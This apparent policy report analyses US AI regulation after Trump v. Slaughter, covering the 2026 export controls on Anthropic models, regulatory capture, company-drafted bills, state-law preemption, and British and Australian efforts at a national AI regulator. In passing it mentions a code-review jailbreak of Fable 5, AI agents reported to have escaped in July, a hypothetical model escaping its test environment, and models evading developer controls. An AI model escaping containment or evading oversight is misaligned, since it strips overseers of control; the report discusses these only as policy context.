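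The US Supreme Court overruled that decision on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025 President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. He counted three of the FTC's powers as executive: writing binding rules, deciding cases in its own hearings, and suing companies in court.

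An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers and probably two. Roberts's defense of presidential control would also apply to it. He argued that voters who dislike how an agency behaves should know whom to blame and be able to vote that person out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887.

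The Federal Reserve is the one clear exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve's governors and let Lisa Cook keep her seat while she contested her removal. The majority traced the Federal Reserve's independence to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the early Congresses had kept out of the president's full control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that judges may look for a similar founding-era precedent before they protect officials at other agencies. There is no obvious precedent of that age for an AI commission.

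For this reason Sunstein thinks it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can create an independent AI commission. The ruling leaves the most room for independence if a body exercises no executive power. Roberts cited an older case that distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature." Congress could perhaps protect from removal the members of a board that investigated AI accidents and published its findings, but that board could not order a company to do anything.

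Sunstein suggests that a president could instead publicly promise to remove commissioners only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, and recent history gives little reason to rely on one. In June 2025, a year before the ruling, Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, although a statute still protected its members from being removed without one.

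An office inside a department, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, is even easier for a president to control. The Court did not decide whether a president can personally fire officials whom a department head appoints, but that would rarely matter here, because the president can fire a Secretary who refuses to fire them.

### The export controls of June 2026

Two weeks before the ruling, the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company withdrew both models within hours.

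The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about one in Fable 5. Lau and colleagues report that senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily and that Dario Amodei refused. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

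The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But someone who prompts Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that answer as a release of the technology. It also points out that the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, although the provision it cited concerns military intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already applied.

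Some signs suggest that the June order had a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

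However, later that month the White House persuaded OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organizations, so Anthropic was not the only target. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security.

The controls ended through negotiation. Officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the controls entirely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments, which according to DW included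 detecting and addressing security risks. Anthropic also said it would let the government test its models before release. Bove notes that the company was preparing to go public, so it had a strong reason to settle.

This shows that officials could pull a product from the world market and obtain promises from its maker without publishing a standard or proving a disputed fact, though it does not prove that the administration acted out of spite. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary reviews and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that the White House then used the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had."

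After *Slaughter*, Congress can do little to control who makes such decisions, but it can still set rules for making them. A statute can define the danger that justifies an order, require written findings, set an expiry date and let a court review the evidence. A president could not legally change the statutory definition, even by replacing the official who applies it. The FRONTIER Act includes most of these provisions.

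### How an industry captures its regulator

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, rarely requires bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that a few companies with a lot at stake will work much harder to shape the rules than millions of customers who each lose a little. The Civil Aeronautics Board, a standard example, decided which airlines could fly between American states and approved no new major airline from 1938 to 1978.

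An AI regulator would be vulnerable because it would need so much from the companies. Developers have the best information about their models, and in June the government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, an Anthropic investor and computing supplier that also develops its own models. Few people have trained a frontier model, and the regulator would have to recruit many of them from companies that pay far more than the government and might later hire them back. If the companies also funded the regulator, a long dispute with one of them could threaten the regulator's income.

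Research on staff who move to industry gives mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) found that lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission who later left for private firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively, though some groups of lawyers showed signs of leniency. An official who approves AI models would be in a position more like that of the examiner, who can please a future employer by granting its patents, than that of the lawyer, who can impress one by winning a hard case.

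Bank supervision offers a cleaner comparison, because federal and state officials take turns examining the same banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Concern for the local economy explained more of the leniency. National AI officials might be lenient for a similar reason if they believed their decisions would affect the race with China.

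Capture is not always permanent. In 1978 Congress opened the airline market to competition over the objections of most large airlines, and the Civil Aeronautics Board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn, supported the change. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn that critics often see capture wherever a company likes a rule. They ask for evidence that the rule harms the public and that the industry's influence produced it, which is a useful standard for judging the AI companies' own proposals.

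### What the companies want

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and the government would have to prove its case in court.

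Independent evaluators would periodically examine the companies and their models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and that the companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it.

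Safety advocates were "viscerally angry," according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

The first criticism is right, although the two texts set almost the same threshold of harm. The FRONTIER Act would let the government act before going to court, and its IVOs would need a license, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would only have to register. Hashim's second criticism depends on whether the government's current powers are lawful. The draft would take away a strong power if the June order was legal, but would give the government a clear, narrow one if it was not.

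Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's policy ideas written as a bill. He said the draft left out some things the company would like in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and objects that a company's first draft can become the starting point for everyone else's negotiations. Anthropic agreed to revise the text.

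The draft's narrow terms would protect Anthropic from a repeat of what happened in June. A jailbreak that exposed a few known flaws would almost certainly not have met the $1 billion test. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei had asked that month for government power to block dangerous models, together with protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." But the draft's terms would also restrain an honest official who had good evidence of a serious danger that was not yet imminent. A better way to prevent abuse would be to keep the court and the written findings but lower the level of proof for short orders.

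Amodei went further in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture." His charge has some basis, because a company that helps write a law can fit the law to its existing practices. But the waiting period would mostly delay the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. The October draft supports his charge better than this plan does, because the draft would let companies pay lightly regulated evaluators. The charge applies at least as well to the White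 House accord, which Sacks praised, because its signers set their own standards.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed instead that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

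Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published the company's own figures and offered to cooperate. Kaplan warned that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could train a model to do dangerous work without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The proposal would also leave a regulator dependent on industry for information unless officials measured the models themselves, using text the companies had never seen. Altman and Brockman are asking for an agreement among companies, and its value would depend on whether an outsider could reject a company's evidence of safety.

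### Safeguards and their records

#### Fixed terms

Fixed terms are meant to protect officials from the president. Congress gave the director of the FBI a ten-year term in 1976, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. Christopher Wray, the next director, resigned in January 2025 with more than two years left, after Trump said he would replace him. A fixed term now does little more than limit how long an official can serve. Senate confirmation is a stronger check, since senators can reject a replacement who seems too close to the president or to a company.

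#### Mixed membership

Reserving seats for both parties and for people outside the industry could make it harder for a president or a company to control a board. The law still limits how many FTC members may come from one party, but after *Slaughter* a president can fire the members from outside the president's party and leave their seats empty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes two ways Congress could respond. Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present before a board acts, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision.

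At most three of the Federal Election Commission's six members may belong to one party, and enforcement takes four votes. These rules have made it hard for either party to use the commission against the other, but they have also produced frequent deadlocks. In 2025 the commission lost so many members that it could not vote on enforcement. An AI board with the same rules could be unable to act in an emergency. To prevent this, Congress could let the chair alone issue a short-term order and require votes from members of both parties to extend it.

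#### Conflict rules

Conflict-of-interest rules address the companies' influence. The Food and Drug Administration has long used them because it seeks advice from outside doctors, many of whom have worked for drug companies. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 of its advisory meetings and found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the outcome of any vote. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) found that members with ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote for its drug, while those with ties to several companies were not.

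An AI board could exclude people with a stake in a single developer and still use experts who have advised several. Stock is a particular problem in AI because former employees may own shares worth millions of dollars. Requiring them to sell before taking office would be more reliable than asking them to step aside from some votes.

#### Bans on moving to industry

A waiting period before officials can work for a company they oversaw also limits industry influence. In 2015 an employee of the board that inspects American auditors took confidential inspection plans with him when he left for the accounting firm KPMG. Others later leaked more, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

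But bans have drawbacks. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Marc Law and Cheryl Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with bans were less likely to take private jobs afterwards than those in states without them, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. An AI regulator already short of experts might do better with a one-year ban that covered only senior officials and those who had examined a particular company.

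#### Fees

Industry funding can free a regulator from yearly budget fights, but it can also make the regulator dependent on the companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it oversaw, which could leave its supervision by switching to a different kind of bank charter. Washington Mutual supplied up to 15% of the office's income. The office was slow to act on the bank's risky mortgages, and in 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the office two years later.

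AI companies could not choose a different national regulator, as banks could, so compulsory fees would be safer than they were in banking. But fees do not protect an agency from its own leadership. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom Trump had appointed acting director, requested no money for the next quarter.

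#### Government assignment of auditors

If a public body chooses a company's auditor, the auditor no longer has to please the company to get more work. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that this can work, though assignment was only one of the changes it tested. The US Senate voted 64 to 35 in 2010 to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, after the agencies had given high ratings to bad mortgage investments. The final law instead required a study first, and regulators never adopted the system.

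Registration is a weaker protection. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a new California law will create a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bar unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. That could keep out unqualified firms, but companies could still choose a lenient auditor.

Government assignment also creates a new risk of political abuse, because an administration could send the harshest evaluators to a company it disliked. Congress could prevent this by requiring a random draw, as in Gujarat, from a pool of licensed evaluators, with exceptions only for conflicts of interest and missing expertise. Officials would still control who got a license.

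## Should a national body replace state AI laws?

Many groups that want federal regulation of AI oppose the leading federal bills because the bills would create national oversight but also cancel state laws. State laws also provide a check that a federal office may lack, because a president can replace the officials who run the office, while state attorneys general do not answer to the president.

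Sponsors combine federal rules with a provision replacing state laws partly to win votes. A single national standard appeals to Republicans and companies that might otherwise see a federal bill as one more set of rules. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one that "can actually pass this Congress," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Opponents fear that state laws would disappear at once and Congress would never strengthen the federal ones. Industry groups also opposed the June draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

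### Floor, ceiling and freeze

Suppose federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and one state wants a report within 24 hours. A model escapes from its test environment at noon on Monday. The company's deadline depends on how Congress treats state law:

- Under a federal floor, states may exceed the national minimum. The company must report to the state by noon on Tuesday and to the federal government by noon on Thursday.
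- Under a ceiling, states may not go beyond the national rule. The state's deadline is void, and the company has until Thursday.
- Under a temporary freeze, the company also has until Thursday, but the state's deadline returns when the freeze ends, unless Congress renews it.

Some freezes block only new state laws, so the 24-hour rule would stay in force if the state had passed it before the freeze began. Others also suspend existing state laws.

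OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law takes an approach called "reverse federalism." The Institute for Security and Technology explains that Congress would copy recent state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Companies would keep roughly the duties they have now, but states could not add new ones if they discovered new dangers.

### The executive order of December 2025

Congress twice considered blocking state AI laws in 2025 without creating a federal regulator. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, and in December negotiators left a similar measure out of the annual defense bill. Days later, President Trump signed an executive order that sought a "minimally burdensome" national policy by other means:

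- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered onerous, and states that had them could lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the FTC would consider national policies that might override state rules.
- White House advisers would draft a bill to preempt conflicting state laws. It would spare laws on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

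The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it might force models to give false answers.

Only Congress can reliably displace state AI laws. A president cannot cancel them by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court made one of the task force's likely arguments harder to win. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. A judge could likewise let California set conditions for a model that a company trains in Texas.

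### The state-law clauses in the bills

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have proposed two quite different clauses, one in the June draft of the Great American AI Act and the other in the FRONTIER Act as they introduced it in July:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| What states may not do | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
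| What states may still do | Apply general laws, and regulate models once companies release them | Apply general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect minors, and set rules for government purchases |
| Duration | Three years | No end date |
| Federal deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A state's 24-hour rule, for an escape during testing | Probably void | Probably void |
| A state's 24-hour rule, for an accident after release | Probably valid | Probably void |

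The July clause is much narrower than the June draft. The June draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its nearest replacement for the training-data law was a pilot project to design a template for documenting models and data.

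Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would raise leading state laws to "nationwide standards." This was only partly true, even for the frontier AI laws. The draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports matched California's, but New York and Illinois require reports within 72 hours.

The July text takes more power from the states over incident reports, which it lists as a subject they may not regulate. It also leaves a gap, because states could not require reports about AI models of any size, while the federal duty to report would cover only frontier models. If a smaller model broke into a company's servers, the developer might not have to tell any government.

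Whether the bill overrides existing state laws depends on what "new" means. It could cover only obligations that a state adopts after the bill passes, which would leave the California, New York and Illinois laws in force, or it could cover any obligation beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at those three laws, so the sponsors probably intend the second meaning. Congress should state the intended meaning in the bill, because otherwise judges will have to choose.

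The clause would also stop a state from licensing frontier models, because it covers any pre-release approval requirement that concerns catastrophic risk. But a state could apparently still require a working off switch, because that is not a disclosure, an audit or a report.

Both the FRONTIER Act and the June draft would take power from the states before the federal duties began. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have at least a year to publish a safety framework, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. California's law already imposes both duties. If the clause covers existing laws, California could lose the power to enforce them months before federal officials gained it. The June draft would have frozen state laws for three years, but audits could have started a year into the freeze and would have ended with it. Congress could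 avoid the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal equivalent took effect.

A court could create a longer gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive judicial review. Judges who strike down part of a statute often leave the rest in force, so developers could escape the federal duties while the ban on state duties remained. A clause reviving the state laws if the federal duties were struck down would prevent this.

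Trahan published a summary of the revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The summary cannot settle what would happen to state laws, because a single word in the full text could change the answer. Anthropic's leaked draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording the company admitted was "not precise enough," Stanciuc reported.

### The letter and the petition

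More than 130 organizations opposed the June draft in Check My Ads' letter to congressional leaders, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The signers included the Alliance for Secure AI and groups outside AI policy, such as Public Citizen, the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America West, parents' groups, musicians and environmental campaigners. They approved of some of the draft's provisions but wanted Congress to pass those separately, without "a federal ban on state regulation of AI."

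The letter's signers mainly argue that nobody can separate a model's development from its release. If a state bans AI products from helping users build a biological weapon, a company has to train its model to refuse, so it could claim that the state is regulating development. The signers fear that such claims would threaten laws on child safety, discrimination and even self-driving cars.

The letter overstates what the draft would do in court. The draft expressly protected state laws on the "offering, or use" of AI products, and a judge would probably ask what a law regulates, not how a company complies with it. A state rule that self-driving cars must obey traffic laws would very likely survive. But the signers also warn that an attorney general with a small budget may drop a winnable case rather than spend years fighting a rich company over preemption. The July text reduces this risk because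 none of its three subjects covers how a released model must behave.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress and Public Citizen also petitioned the House Democrats' AI commission to oppose preemption. The petition gathered more than 25,000 signatures, including over 3,000 from the districts of the commission's three leaders, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*. Three House districts have about 2.3 million residents, so roughly one in 760 signed. That is enough for a congressional office to notice, but it is little evidence of what most voters there want.

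The narrower July clause divided the critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, now supports the bill because the change met its central concern, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the displacement of state safeguards and points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the clause's three subjects do not include retaliation against employees.

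### The case for one national rule

Developers release the same models everywhere, so they may follow one large state's strict rule nationwide. People in the other 49 states would then be affected by a decision of legislators they did not elect, whereas Congress represents all of them. The federal government can also run classified tests for weapons risks and negotiate with China, neither of which a state can do well. Both jobs are good reasons to have a national body, but the federal government could do them while state laws stayed in force.

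The cost of state laws and the conflicts between them are more direct reasons to override them. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* argues that inconsistent state rules add to the burden on startups. It asks for a targeted, temporary freeze so Congress can write a national framework before the states' early choices become permanent. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, also wants to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork."

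The cost of complying with state laws depends heavily on how many states pass them and how much the laws differ. Suppose each state law costs a developer $500,000 a year in lawyers, reports and staff time. California's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. A company of that size could easily afford to comply with three laws, which would cost $1.5 million, or 0.3% of its revenue. Fifty laws would cost it $25 million, or 5%, and give it good reason to complain.

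### The evidence on conflicts and costs

The main duties in the three state frontier AI laws differ but do not conflict. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's longer one, and a developer that hires an auditor for Illinois breaks no rule elsewhere. The laws would conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, such as publishing test results. IAPP's *A view from DC* found that the June draft's rules for frontier models were "remarkably similar" in scope to all three laws.

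There is little evidence on cost. Alliance for the Future gives no figures, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so nobody can measure the cost of complying with all three. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research group that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. But that estimate assumed every state would pass a law, and privacy laws affect companies throughout the economy, whereas the frontier laws apply to a small number of developers.

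Data breach laws offer a closer comparison, since they also require companies to report security failures. California passed the first in 2002, and every state had one by 2018, but Congress never passed a general national version. Companies have had to track many different deadlines and definitions, but the laws seem to have helped the public. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after they adopted such laws and found that identity theft from breaches fell by about 6%. This history supports the claim that states can act usefully while Congress does nothing, but it also shows that 50 separate laws can last for decades.

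Banking is an imperfect comparison for AI, but it shows the risk of removing state rules without enforcing strong federal ones. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Di Maggio and Kermani found in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (2017) that these banks then lent more in states that had such laws, and that lending and house prices later fell more sharply in those states.

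The states have also supplied many of the ideas in the federal bills. IAPP notes that the June draft built on the Illinois requirement for outside audits. If Congress had passed an effective moratorium in July 2025, before California's governor signed the first frontier law, Obernolte and Trahan would have had no state frontier laws to copy. A permanent federal ceiling on state rules could stop states from trying new ones just as developers begin to automate their own research.

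Congress could remove much of the duplication without barring states from setting stricter rules. California's law lets state officials accept an incident report made under a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. If every state did the same, a developer could satisfy them all by sending one report to the federal government, and each state could still demand more if the federal rule became too weak.

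## Campaigns for a national AI regulator in Britain, Australia and Canada

Britain, Australia and Canada have all debated a national AI body with a legal mandate. None of the proposals became law, and each government funded a testing institute instead. Britain is now moving toward compulsory powers through a cybersecurity bill.

### Britain

#### The AI Authority

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in November 2023 that would require the government to create an AI Authority. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* sets out the Authority first, followed by clauses on regulatory principles, labeling and public engagement. The Authority would ensure that regulators in different sectors treated AI consistently, and would look for gaps between them, according to Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*.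 It would also accredit independent auditors. Companies would have to appoint an officer responsible for their use of AI, but they would not need the Authority's permission to release a model.

The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed that month because of the general election. Holmes reintroduced it on March 4, 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* records no further stage, and that session of Parliament ended in the spring of 2026.

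The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that the Nuffield Foundation set up in 2018, has made a more detailed case for legislation. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) found that no regulator was clearly responsible for some important uses of AI, such as recruitment. *Safe before Sale* (2023) proposed a system of oversight for the most capable models, based on American drug approval, with checks at several stages of development. Holmes's *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) quotes the institute's judgment, which draws on its polling, that the government's approach is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes."

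#### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, runs a separate campaign aimed at superintelligence. In December 2024 its staff began writing to members of Parliament they did not know, offering private briefings and then asking each member to publicly support binding rules. By May 5, 2026, 125 members of the two houses had signed its statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is fewer than one in ten, but ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists prominent supporters from several parties, including Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister who argued against Holmes's bill while in office.

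ControlAI also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would prohibit developing superintelligence, restrict the abilities that might lead to it and start work on an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the House of Commons, was due to propose it on September 8, 2026. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that bills without government backing usually fail and often serve to draw attention to an issue.

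The group also advised on an amendment that would let the government shut down British data centers in an AI emergency. More than ten members of the Commons supported it. A shutdown would have little effect on a model running in Texas, and American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

#### Labour's promise

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to place "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." It won, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, included a similar commitment. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Rough (2026), records that no bill followed. In July 2025 Lord Vallance, then a science minister, said that a promised consultation would not appear in September and declined to give another date, according to Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence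 Service*. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

Holmes asked ministers to explain themselves in a Lords debate on June 4, 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use," because existing regulators understand their industries. The government had written to 19 of them in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Lord Markham, a Conservative, thought one regulator could not cover fields as different as health, defense and the media.

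Those are reasonable objections to a single regulator for every use of AI, but they don't explain why Labour dropped its own promise, which applied to only a few developers. When Holmes asked what would happen in an area with no competent regulator, Lloyd answered only in general terms, about balancing consistency against other aims.

Other speakers wanted different bodies. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, asked for a commission like the Warnock committee, which studied fertility treatment and embryo research from 1982 to 1984. Parliament accepted that committee's advice to create a licensing authority, which is an encouraging precedent for people who want an inquiry before a regulator. But the authority did not open until 1991, and two medical bodies ran a voluntary licensing scheme in the meantime.

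#### The AI Security Institute

The British government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Lloyd told the Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards after seeing its findings. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, said it was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

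The peers disagreed about what this success showed. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, took Anthropic's cooperation as a sign that companies have a commercial reason to put safety first. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, warned that a more profit-driven company might be less careful. The institute cannot make such a company hand over its model.

Tarassenko worried that a future government could close the institute overnight because it is a unit inside a government department. He had proposed a bill to make it an independent body in law, with a duty to test advanced models and advise Parliament. The bill failed to win a place in the ballot that gives some members' bills time for debate.

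#### The cybersecurity bill

The government changed its approach after OpenAI's agents escaped in July. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also raised a conflict of interest in her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic while continuing to chair a public research agency that funds work on AI.

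On October 12 Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced measures that included a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), though he had no power to order this.

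A week later ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalize those that refused. A developer could fall under the law if an energy company or data center relied on its model. Smith objects that ministers added such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine them.

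The clause could give Britain stronger powers over foreign developers than Holmes's bill would, but it depends on a model's connection to an essential service, so it may not cover a model still used only in its developer's own laboratory. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

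In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee's chair, Sobel, was to propose ControlAI's bill, but the report is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed frontier models directly in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report notes that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, compulsory incident reports and a power to halt a release. The committee also suggests that developers may need a legal duty to prevent harm, like the duty of care in the US Senate's draft. Governments normally answer such reports within two months,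 so a reply is due in January 2027.

### Australia

The Australian Human Rights Commission, an independent public body, recommended an AI Safety Commissioner in *Human Rights and Technology* (2021), the result of a three-year inquiry. The commissioner would have held an independent office created by statute, with four tasks:

- helping existing regulators build technical skills
- monitoring and investigating how organizations use AI, especially where human rights are at risk
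- giving policymakers independent expert advice
- publishing guidance for companies and government on following the law

If a bank's software had unfairly rejected loan applications from Indigenous customers, the AI commissioner could have investigated, helped the financial regulator understand the software and told other banks how to avoid the problem. Only the financial regulator or a court could have imposed a penalty. The AI commissioner would have been closer to an independent standards body. The title "commissioner" is misleading because Australia's eSafety Commissioner is a regulator and can order websites to remove harmful material.

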